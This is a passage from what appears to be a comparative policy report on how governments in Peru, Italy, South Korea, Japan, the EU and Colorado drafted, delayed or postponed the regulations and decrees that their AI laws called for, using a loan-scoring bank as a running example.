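But a lack of staff does not explain why OMB met a presidential deadline of 150 days after missing a statutory one of 270. OMB seems to have acted faster the second time because the White House wanted it to. By late 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a political priority, and officials knew that the president's staff were tracking the deadlines, which they had little reason to think anyone was doing in 2021.

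Changes of administration can explain only part of the federal delay. President Trump signed the AI in Government Act 24 days before leaving office, so all its deadlines fell to officials who had not asked for it. That could explain a slow start, but hardly a delay that lasted most of President Biden's term. The next change, in 2025, affected the content of the guidance more than its timing. California had the same governor from the 2020 vote to the final regulations, so a change of administration does not explain the delay there.

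The two cases differ most clearly in the role of lobbying. There is no sign that companies held up the federal guidance, which was addressed to government agencies and imposed few direct costs on anyone else. In California, business opposition came too late to explain the missed 2022 deadline, but it helps to explain why the first regulations were enforced late and the last ones were narrowed. If the agency had finished in 2022, before ChatGPT and the political argument over AI that followed, far fewer people would have tried to change its rules on automated decisions.

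## Peru and Italy: AI laws that set the government a deadline

Legislatures in Peru and Italy set deadlines for the government itself, rather than for agencies as in the American cases, but the consequences of missing them were very different. Peru's Congress ordered the government to issue an AI regulation within 90 working days, and the government took more than two years. Italy's parliament gave its government a power to legislate on AI that would expire after twelve months, and the government issued its main decree three days before the limit.

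### Peru's law of principles

Peru published Law 31814, the Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), on 5 July 2023. The law, which aims to promote AI, has six principles, five articles and one final provision. The principles include a risk-based approach to safety, respect for privacy and the ethical development of AI. CELE, a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, noted that the law states them only in general terms.

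The law put the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, an office under the prime minister, in charge of supervising AI and required it to report to Congress every year. It contained no prohibited uses, risk categories or penalties. Its definition of AI was partly promotional, describing a technology that could improve people's well-being and raise productivity. A bank that scored loan applicants with AI could not have learned from this law what it had to do.

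The final provision ordered the government to approve a regulation within 90 working days of the law taking effect. Peruvian laws normally take effect the day after publication, so the deadline fell around mid-November 2023. The law had no provision for a missed deadline.

### Almost 22 months late

The government released its first draft on 2 May 2024, more than five months after the deadline, and took comments until 1 June, according to the law firm PRCP (2024). It held a second consultation from 25 November to 6 December 2024. A government commission on regulatory quality then had to approve an analysis of the regulation's likely effects. The prime minister's office (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros) published the final text in the official gazette on 9 September 2025 as Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025).

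That was almost 22 months after the deadline. In the preamble, the government cited the provision that required it to approve a regulation but did not mention the 90-day limit.

Peru's deadline of 90 working days was probably never realistic. The work took 26 months, close to the 24 months that Canada's government had planned for the first regulations under its own AI bill. But the short deadline does not explain why the first draft appeared only after the deadline had passed. A change of president does not explain it either, because Dina Boluarte signed both the law and the decree. Peru also already had a supervising office, whereas California had to create a regulator first.

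### What the decree added

The decree has 36 articles and supplies most of what the law lacked. It sorts uses of AI into three classes.

- **Prohibited uses** include manipulating people's decisions by deception, mass surveillance without a legal basis, and predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile of their personality. The decree also bans real-time biometric identification to categorise people in public places, but exempts preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes, from murder to illegal mining.
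- **High-risk uses** include decisions about hiring and dismissal, access to social programmes and health services, credit scoring, and the assessment of children at school.
- **Acceptable uses** are all the rest.

The bank's loan-scoring system is therefore high-risk, although a system that only detected fraud would not count as credit scoring. The bank must tell applicants in advance, in plain terms, what the system is for and what kinds of decision it can make. It must keep an up-to-date record of the system's data sources and logic. Its staff must have the training to question the system's results and the power to overrule them.

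Public bodies have heavier duties. A ministry must assess the impact of a high-risk system before developing or introducing it, whereas this assessment is voluntary for the bank. Public bodies must also adopt an internal AI policy, audit the security of their systems and publish the source code of publicly funded AI systems. The Peruvian digital-rights group Hiperderecho recognised in *IA en el Perú* (2025) that the regulation, unlike the law, set concrete obligations for different actors.

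Enforcement is the weakest part. The secretariat can request information, issue recommendations and technical alerts, and refer suspected violations to other authorities. It can also report officials to the comptroller general, who audits the Peruvian state, if they fail to implement the regulation. The decree creates no fines of its own, and the government could hardly have added them, because Peruvian law generally requires a statute for new administrative penalties and Congress had provided none. The decree also gives public bodies no additional money to implement it.

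Members of Congress have since proposed changes. *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814* (Medina Hermosilla, 2025) proposed amending the law only two months after the regulation appeared. Another bill submitted to the Congreso de la República would make breaches punishable under the existing rules for each sector. Although the government had just missed a similar deadline, the first bill would give it 120 days to adapt the regulation, and the second 120 working days.

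### What has applied in Peru so far

The decree came into force on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's alert *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The prohibitions have applied since that day, because the decree postpones only the transparency rules and the specific duties of public bodies and businesses. Those rules and duties start in stages, counted from the decree's publication.

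| Deadline to comply | Public bodies | Private organisations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Ministries, Congress, courts and autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, the social health insurer and state companies | Transport, commerce and labour; small businesses |
| September 2028 | Municipalities in three of the seven official categories | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microbusinesses |
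| September 2029 | None | All other uses |
| No date | Municipalities in the other four categories, for which the duties are optional | None |

Read literally, the separate dates for small businesses oddly require a small mining company to comply a year before a large one.

The bank's duties have therefore applied since September 2026, more than three years after Congress passed the law. The secretariat must report to a congressional committee by the end of March each year, so its first report covering these duties should arrive in 2027.

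The decree also left some of its content to be written later. The secretariat had 180 working days, until about the beginning of June 2026, to approve ethical guidelines. The prime minister's office had a year to approve two national strategies, one on AI and one on data governance. The secretariat must also write guidelines on transparency and further rules on impact assessments, but the decree gives no specific deadline for either. Like the law, the decree sets no consequence for missing a deadline.

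### How Italy's parliament delegates legislation

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 came into force on 10 October 2025. *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), a client note from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, described it as the first comprehensive framework law on AI in any EU member state. The law supplements the EU AI Act, which applies directly in Italy.

Unlike Peru's law, Italy's contained some definite rules from the start. Lawyers and other professionals must tell clients which AI systems they use. Judges must themselves make every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence. Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading a deceptive AI-generated image, video or voice recording of a person without consent can go to prison for one to five years.

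For much of the rest, parliament delegated its own legislative power to the government. Article 76 of the Italian constitution allows this only if parliament defines the subject, lays down guiding principles and criteria, and sets a time limit. The government can then issue a legislative decree, which has the same rank as an Act of parliament and, unlike an ordinary regulation, can amend existing Acts.

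The government's power to issue decrees ends when the time limit expires. If it issued a decree afterwards, the Constitutional Court could annul it for exceeding the delegation. A government that still wanted the rules would have to ask parliament for a new delegation or put an ordinary bill through both chambers. Parliament can extend the limit, but only by passing a law.

Law 132 contains three delegations, each with a limit of twelve months:

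1. **Adapting Italian law to the EU AI Act.** This includes giving national authorities the power to inspect and fine, providing training in AI, and regulating its use by the police.
2. **Unlawful development and use of AI.** This covers the removal of illegal content, new criminal offences, the use of AI in criminal investigations and the burden of proof when someone sues for harm.
3. **Data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI.** The government was to define the rights and duties of those who use them, along with remedies and penalties.

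Some criteria are more detailed than others. On criminal law, for instance, parliament specified that the new offences should punish people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt safety measures, if this creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or national security. On the police, it asked only for "specific" rules and left their content to the government.

The same law also sets deadlines like Peru's. The health minister had 120 days to issue a decree on processing personal data for medical research, and the labour minister had 90 days to issue one settling the membership of an observatory on AI at work. These are ordinary ministerial decrees, so Article 76 does not apply to them, and a minister who misses the deadline can still issue the decree.

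### The decree that arrived three days early

The twelve months ended on 10 October 2026. The government spent the first eight months preparing drafts and approved two in a preliminary vote on 10 June. Ferrari (2026), a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, explained that the first covered the powers of the authorities, penalties, supervised testing of AI systems, training and employment. The second covered police use of AI and civil and criminal liability.

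The government presented the drafts as an achievement. Its press release, the Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), described the first draft by starting with training, which it called the enabling condition of the national AI strategy. Alfredo Mantovano, an under-secretary in the prime minister's office, said the decrees and Law 132 made Italy the first nation with comprehensive national legislation on AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Ferrari pointed out that the drafts could still change.

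On 3 July the government sent the first draft to parliament, where it became number 421. The government must give parliamentary committees a chance to comment on such drafts, but it can proceed without their opinion after a fixed period. Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with parliament, asked for an urgent review in a letter printed with the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). He acknowledged that the opinions of the data protection authority, the regions and local governments, and the two national AI agencies were missing, and promised to forward them when they arrived. The data protection authority's opinion, Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), is dated 14 July, eleven days after the government sent the draft to parliament.

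Ciriani justified the urgency by saying that the rules needed to come into force as soon as possible, and did not mention the October limit. But eight months had passed and several opinions were still outstanding, so little time remained for parliament to suggest changes and for the government to make them.

The government issued the decree on 7 October 2026 as Legislative Decree 179. It appeared in the Official Gazette the next day and came into force on 23 October, according to *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* on the legal website Studio Cataldi. The National Cybersecurity Agency became the general supervisor of AI systems on the market. Financial regulators supervise certain high-risk systems in banking and insurance, and the data protection authority supervises sensitive areas such as biometrics and justice.

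The decree also protects workers. In the June draft, an employer could not hire, discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated decision. A person with the authority to override the system's result had to make the final decision, and workers could ask for an explanation they could understand.

Some details still depend on later rules. For example, the draft left teacher training to a decree by the education minister but kept the ministry's 2025 guidelines in force until the decree was issued, so schools would have guidance even if the minister was late.

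### What remains of the three delegations

| Subject | Legal basis in Law 132 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities, penalties, training and other adaptation to the EU AI Act | Article 24(1) | Decree 179 in force since 23 October |
| Police use of AI | Article 24(1) | Draft sent to parliament; final adoption unconfirmed |
| Unlawful AI and liability | Article 24(3) | Draft sent to parliament; final adoption unconfirmed |
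| Data and algorithms for training AI | Article 16 | Decree 179 covers trade secrets |

It is unclear whether the government also issued the second decree, on policing and liability, in time. For the part on liability, Law 132 gave parliamentary committees 60 days to comment. If that period ended after the October deadline or less than 30 days before it, the deadline was extended by 60 days, to 9 December. This required the government to send the draft around mid-July or later. Parliament numbered the draft 418, three places before one that arrived on 3 July, so the government presumably sent it too early for the extension. If so, the government's power to legislate on liability ended on 10 October unless it had used the power by then or parliament had extended it.

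The extension rule protects parliament's chance to comment by giving the government two more months if it sends its draft near the end of the twelve-month limit. A government that sends its draft early gets no extra time, so the rule has the awkward effect of making the limit less strict for one that sends it late.

The third delegation, in Article 16, called for a comprehensive set of rules on the use of training data and methods. Decree 179 falls within that subject because it extends trade-secret protection to material used in training AI, and one chapter of the draft repeated the article's wording about "data, algorithms and mathematical methods". But the explanatory report gave Article 24 as the decree's basis, and the preamble of the Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo* cited Article 76 of the constitution as the general basis. Protecting a company's secrets is only part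 of what Article 16 called for, so the government may have let some of this power lapse even though it legislated on the subject.

### A late duty and a lost power

Peru's government could issue its decree after the 90-day deadline because it did not need new authority from Congress. It based the decree on Article 118 of Peru's constitution, which gives the president a general power to make regulations under existing laws. The deadline only set when the government should use that power. In Italy, the power to make the rules belonged to parliament, and the government could use it only until its deadline.

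| | Peru's regulation | Italy's legislative decrees |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 90 working days | Twelve months, with a possible extension |
| Effect of missing the date | The duty remains and the power continues | The power ends |
| What a later government can do | Issue the regulation | Ask parliament for a new delegation or an ordinary Act |
| Main cost of delay to a government that wants the rules | Criticism | Losing the chance to make them by decree |
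| Main cost to a government that does not want them | Criticism for as long as the rules are missing | Criticism, but no continuing duty |

The last two rows show why a deadline like Italy's can either speed up the rules or help a minister avoid them. A minister who wants the rules has a strong reason to finish on time, because missing the date means going back to parliament, where opponents can reopen the whole question. But one who would prefer no rules can let the year run out, since Italian courts do not order a government to use a delegated legislative power. Once the power has lapsed, a successor who wants the rules cannot revive it without parliament. In Peru, such a successor could have finished the regulation at any time.

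Italy's constitution limits how long a delegation can last, which protects parliament by preventing the government from keeping legislative power indefinitely. The limit was not designed to make governments produce rules. A legislature that also wanted to ensure there were rules would need to provide for government inaction, for example with a basic rule in the Act that applied until a decree replaced it.

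So far, the Italian record mostly shows that a deadline hurries the government. Italy's government finished a decree of about fifty articles within the year, although parliament had to begin its review without several required opinions. Peru's government had not even published a draft by its deadline. But this comparison makes the Italian method look more effective than it is, because Italy allowed itself nearly three times as long and the EU AI Act supplied much of the content. EU law also obliged Italy to give its authorities effective powers, so the government had a reason to issue Decree 179 even without an expiring delegation.

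The liability decree is a better test of the time limit because the EU AI Act did not require Italy to change its rules on suing for harm. If the government let that delegation lapse, a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system would have to prove the case under Italy's existing rules on evidence. Parliament would then have to pass another law before the government could change the burden of proof by decree.

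## South Korea's AI law and the decree that filled it

South Korea's parliament also left much of its AI law for the government to fill in. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 and set it to start on 22 January 2026. The president signed the decree that filled in most of the details on 21 January 2026, so the Act has never been in force without them. However, the ministry in charge suspended fines and most investigations for at least the first year.

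### What depended on the decree

The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the Act's main duties concern high-impact systems, very large models and generative AI. An enforcement decree, signed by the president, usually completes a Korean statute.

| Subject | Fixed in the Act | Left to the decree |
|---|---|---|
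| High-impact AI | Ten areas of use, and the duties of companies that offer such systems | Any further areas, and the details of how to classify a system |
| Safety of very large models | Duties to assess and reduce risks | The amount of computing that triggers the duties |
| Generated content | Duties to tell users and to label the output | Methods and exceptions |
| Foreign companies | A duty to appoint a domestic representative | The size at which the duty applies |

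According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary, the decree applies the safety duties to a model if its training used a total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations), it uses cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Korea's.

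A foreign company with no office in South Korea needs a representative there if, in the previous year, it had:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$670 million);
- AI revenue of at least 10 billion won; or
- more than a million Korean users a day, on average, over the last three months.

The decree lets companies label ordinary AI output either visibly or with a machine-readable watermark, but users must be able to clearly recognise the label on a deepfake. Companies don't have to label output that is obviously AI-generated, or output from AI they use only for internal business.

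Without the decree, a bank that scored loan applicants with AI would still have had duties under the Act. The Act's list of high-impact areas includes "employment and loan assessments", in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The bank would have had to judge whether its system could significantly affect people's rights. If so, it would have had to tell applicants about the system, manage its risks, prepare to explain its results and put a person in charge of supervising it. The decree added details, such as what the bank must post on its website and how long it must keep its records (five years).

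Without the decree, by contrast, the duties on very large models and foreign companies would have had no thresholds and so would have bound nobody. South Korea's Act therefore needed its decree less than Ontario's AI sections need regulations. However, Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, found that the statute alone offered "scant detail" on the scope of its obligations.

### From draft to adoption

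The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the Act, planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025. It missed that target, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a review for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The ministry presented its first draft, with 34 provisions, to a presidential committee on 8 September. Nine days later it released drafts of two notices and five guidelines, which sit below the decree and are more detailed.

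The formal consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December. The Ministry of Science and ICT said in its press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, that it had aimed for the minimum necessary requirements. To reduce uncertainty, it also proposed letting companies ask it whether their systems were high-impact. The ministry would normally answer within 30 days and could extend that period once by another 30.

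Two days after the consultation closed, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). That left little time to consider the last comments, although the ministry had been collecting opinions since September. One trigger for appointing a representative seems to have changed, however. The draft covered foreign companies that the government had asked for data after an incident. Shin & Kim's summary of the final text instead lists companies already fined for disobeying a corrective order, which would cover fewer companies.

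Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the President signed Presidential Decree No. 36053 on 21 January 2026. Companies had known the likely thresholds for months but had the final text for only one day before it took effect. In October 2025, CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, had already argued that a decree finished in December would leave companies too little time to write procedures, train staff and change their products.

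### Why the decree arrived

The Act's fixed starting date was probably the most important reason the ministry finished the decree. The Assembly set that date for the Act, not the decree, so the ministry could have finished late. But companies would then have faced a law in force with key terms undefined, and the ministry would have had to explain why. The ministry missed its own target for the first draft by more than two months but met the date in the statute. Ontario's legislature, by contrast, set no date for its regulations.

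The ministry also wanted to run programmes that depended on the decree, which gave it a reason to finish the document. Korean lawmakers describe 80 to 90% of the Act as promotion of the industry. The draft decree set the terms for supporting research, building training data and designating AI clusters, as well as the duties on companies. The ministry also already existed and had staff, unlike California's new privacy agency.

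Cross-party support protected the Act from a change of government. The Assembly had merged 19 bills. By Shin & Kim's count, five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. The responsible committee approved the merged bill unanimously, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Yoon Suk Yeol was then impeached, and Lee Jae Myung, from the former opposition, won the 2025 election. His government completed the law, which his side had helped to write. In Britain, a change of ministers within one party had been enough to end the age-verification scheme.

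Companies' wish for certainty is a weaker explanation. They did want to know the thresholds, but many also used the uncertainty to ask for more time. Industry mostly wanted a clear decree and a long delay before enforcement. CCIA called for an enforcement moratorium of at least six months, preferably a year, and at least one lawmaker proposed postponing the law until January 2029.

### A year without fines

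Industry largely got that delay. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties, so they have applied since 22 January 2026. But it suspended fines for at least a year and said it would investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations.

There was a fair case for some delay because the final decree appeared so late. The fines are also small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about US$20,000), or 0.003% of the revenue of a company that earns 1 trillion won. A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. But if it has no plan for managing risks, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem.

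Suspending investigations may therefore matter more than suspending fines. A bank that ignores the Act is unlikely to receive even a corrective order, and the ministry learns little about how many companies comply. The first year gives almost no evidence of whether the rules change what companies do.

The suspension is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the newspaper Electronic Times reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, had asked the government to extend it. The federation argued that the transparency standards were unclear and that the notice on the duties of high-impact AI companies was not yet final. An AI developer quoted in the federation's report feared having to rebuild systems designed around provisional standards. The government had not announced a decision.

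The ministry's timetable supports the federation's case. In September, Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reported that the ministry had begun revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, aiming to finish in January 2027 but allowing until the middle of that year. If the revision takes that long and the ministry does not extend the suspension, companies could face fines while the guidance is still changing. If it does extend the suspension, every later revision could become a reason for another extension. Lee recommends phasing in enforcement, with higher penalties, instead of extending the suspension for everyone.

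### Too unclear, or too narrow?

Companies' questions suggest where the rules are hard to follow. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to Jo (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. These totals do not show that the law is unusually confusing, since any new law produces questions, but many of the complaints are specific. For example, a company that uses an invisible watermark must also tell users at least once, in words or by voice, that AI made the content. Critics say this removes most of the watermark's advantage.

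High-impact AI is hard to identify partly because of how the Act defines it. A system must be used in a listed area and be capable of a "significant" effect on life, safety or fundamental rights. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Jo that people could reasonably disagree about what is significant. He wanted the test in a statute or binding regulation, not in a ministry notice. A government can therefore issue a decree on time and still leave the hardest question to a document with less legal force.

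Small companies have the most trouble preparing. In a December 2025 survey of 101 start-ups by Startup Alliance, an industry group, only 2% said they had a plan and were carrying it out. The decree was not yet final then, so the survey is weak evidence of how ready start-ups are now.

Civil-society groups have the opposite complaint. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025) reports that they called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry published its draft in November 2025. They objected that the safety duties covered too few systems. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would create loopholes. Lee gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act would require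 a label on such an image but would not help the person in it. A separate law on sexual violence punishes people who make such images in order to distribute them.

Both complaints can be right. A lender may not know whether its system is covered, while a person harmed by a fake image gets no remedy under the Act. Clearer guidelines would help the lender, but giving the victim a remedy would require a change to the Act or another statute.

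### Amendments up to December 2026

The Assembly has kept changing the Act, mostly to promote AI. An amendment passed on 30 December 2025 reorganised the presidential committee and added support for specialists from January 2026. The Assembly again delayed the parts that needed a further decree, this time until 21 July, which left the ministry time to write the details. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the draft decree the ministry published in May. Among other changes, the draft added jobseekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the capital region to the people entitled to a say in AI policy because they have difficulty using AI. The amendments took effect on schedule, according to the newspaper Edaily.

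In October the news agency Newspim reported a further amendment, which requires AI training data built through government projects to be made available on a central platform. A bill to divide the labelling duty between AI model developers and the companies that use their models was still in committee in September. Seoul Shinmun reported that in November the government adopted a plan to rely on the Basic Act and existing laws before proposing new AI statutes, with separate laws for gaps such as defence.

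### Japan's law, which promises few duties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, also leaves companies with few binding rules, but for a different reason. It sets up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan. It tells businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that don't. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice.

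Japan's Act has no clause requiring "prescribed" lenders to assess their systems, so a Japanese bank that scores loan applicants is not waiting for a missing regulation. Critics who think Japan should regulate AI more strictly are objecting to the law its parliament passed, not to a failure to complete it. Ontario's Act, by contrast, lists duties that still depend on missing regulations. Counting Japan's law as another unfilled framework would exaggerate how often governments fail to write promised rules.

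## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law: fixed dates that were moved

South Korea's AI law took effect on the day its parliament had chosen, although the ministry then suspended the fines. The European Union and Colorado also passed AI laws in 2024 with specific duties and starting dates, but both later moved the dates of the most important duties. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, in an amendment that took effect six days before the first of those rules were due to apply. Colorado's legislature postponed its whole law by five months and then replaced it with a narrower one, which starts on 1 January 2027.

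### The EU's original timetable

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which is closer to a statute than to the ministerial rules that framework laws rely on. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it together, and it applies directly in every member state.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its last article set the dates when its parts would apply. Bans on some uses, such as social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025. Duties on the developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed on 2 August 2025, along with the rules on national authorities and most of those on penalties. Most of the rest was due to apply on 2 August 2026, including the rules for a list of high-risk uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. The rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as lifts and medical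 devices, were due to follow on 2 August 2027.

A bank that scored loan applicants could therefore check in 2024 whether its system was on the list and see that it was. The company that built the system would have to manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it worked and design it so that people could oversee it. The bank would have to assign trained staff to that oversight, tell applicants about the system and assess its effect on their fundamental rights. No minister had to prescribe anything first, so the Act was never empty like the AI part of Ontario's statute.

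### The tools that came late

The Act states many of the high-risk duties in general terms, so companies needed help with them. Three things were supposed to be ready before August 2026.

| | Due | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards, which give technical methods for meeting the requirements | April 2025, later August 2025 | One available in October 2026, the rest still in development |
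| Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| National authorities to supervise companies and approve testing bodies | 2 August 2025 | Late enough for the EU to give this as a reason for postponement in July 2026 |

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. That was more than a year before the EU published the Act's final text, so the two bodies began work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating. They also had to turn legal aims such as preventing discrimination into tests that an engineer can run, and they usually work by consensus. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and also the August deadline that the Commission set when it updated its request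 in June.

The Commission has less of an excuse for being late with its own guidelines. The Act set a deadline for them, and the Commission had to consult the member states' representatives but did not need their agreement. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the guidelines as still in draft when the EU published its amendment to the Act in July 2026. The amendment changed a definition that the guidelines had to explain, which may account for some of the later delay but not for the missed February deadline.

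National governments had a year to choose their authorities, and often needed legislation to give those authorities powers. Italy's main decree on this, for example, took effect only in October 2026.

### How a missing standard affects a company

Consider the company that sells the loan-scoring system to the bank.

1. The Act requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not set a percentage or say how to measure it.
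2. A harmonised standard would supply a method. Once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. This is the presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why.
3. Without a standard, the company has the same duty but no presumption. It has to choose its own tests, record its reasons and hope that the authorities in every country where it sells will accept them.
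4. If a standard arrives later and calls for different tests, the company may have to repeat the work to gain the presumption.

For most of the listed uses, a company assesses its own system and declares that it complies, so a missing standard makes compliance harder but doesn't prevent a sale. But a company that sells facial recognition for identifying people at a distance can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it needs an assessment by an independent testing body, which national authorities must first approve. If the standards and the authorities were both late, the company might have no lawful way to put a new product on the market.

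If the standards bodies missed their deadline, the Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" that gave companies the same presumption of conformity. But the Commission was not required to write them (the Act uses "may"), and they were not ready in time either. The preamble to the EU's amendment lists them among the missing tools.

### From a floating date to a fixed one

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025 and usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have made the starting date depend on a Commission decision that standards and other support were adequate. The rules for listed uses would have applied six months after that decision, and the rules for products twelve months after it. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would have applied on 2 December 2027 for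 listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

Parliament and the Council rejected the floating date and kept the two final dates. The high-risk rules therefore cannot start sooner, even if the standards are finished early. But companies can plan for a known date, and the Commission, which was itself late with some of the tools, does not decide when the duties begin.

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in May 2026. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. It took effect three days later because the original date of 2 August was so close. Until then, companies that wanted to be safe had to spend money preparing for the original date, and companies that counted on a delay avoided that expense.

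| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A supervised testing environment for new AI in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

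The omnibus also changed some of the duties themselves.

- **Staff training.** Companies originally had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- **Machinery.** The Act's main high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines such as factory robots. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
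- **Overlapping rules.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because other product laws already give equal protection.
- **Registration.** A company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, although its use is on the list, must still register it. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the final text only reduces the information required.
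- **Sexual images.** Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for the purpose and those whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

The change for machinery makes the Act more like a framework law. A robot maker could previously read its future AI duties in the Act, but now has to wait for the Commission to write them. The EU set a deadline for the Commission to do this but no consequence for missing it.

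The EU's postponement will also have effects after the new dates have passed. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling a single unit in time protects later units of the same model. A loan-scoring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting the rules as long as its design did not change significantly. Under the original timetable, the company would have needed to sell the first unit before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

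### The parts that applied on time

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. The transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026, and the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reminded clients that not everything had been put off. For example, a company must normally design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission had published guidelines on the transparency rules, and companies could follow a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

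General-purpose models are the most useful comparison, because their developers had no harmonised standards either. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not yet requested any by October 2026. The Commission pointed developers to a code of practice, which explains how to comply but does not give them the presumption of conformity. The EU was therefore willing to apply difficult technical duties without standards when it had other guidance.

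The comparison has limits. Only a few companies develop such models, and one body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises them. Many more companies develop high-risk systems, and authorities in 27 countries supervise them. The Commission also could not fine model developers during the first year.

### Was the postponement necessary?

The official reason for the postponement was that standards and authorities were late. According to the preamble to the omnibus, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs further. Small companies would have been affected most. A small company might have paid consultants to interpret the Act in 2026 and paid again when the standards arrived, and in some countries it would have had no authority to ask for guidance.

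One objection is that the delay rewarded the institutions that had caused it. The Commission was late with its guidelines, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. Both then helped postpone company duties that were meant to protect other people. Someone refused a loan by a biased system in 2027 will lack that protection because of delays they had no part in. Experts from affected companies also sit on the committees that write the standards. This doesn't show that they slowed the work on purpose, but some companies benefited from a delay in work they were helping to do.

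Nothing in the omnibus prevents the same thing from happening again. The preamble says that the Commission "should ensure" that the supporting measures are ready in time, but sets no penalty if they are not. If standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument and cite this delay as a precedent.

Companies objected to the content of the Act well before any standard was late. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that executives at 163 companies signed a letter in 2023 that called the planned law bureaucratic. In 2025, 110 companies urged the EU to postpone it, and the German firms Siemens and SAP lobbied for revisions. The missing standards gave companies a better argument and a more modest request, because a delay is easier to defend than repeal.

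The European Consumer Organisation complained that the agreement made the digital environment less safe and created dangerous loopholes. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, was also disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time.

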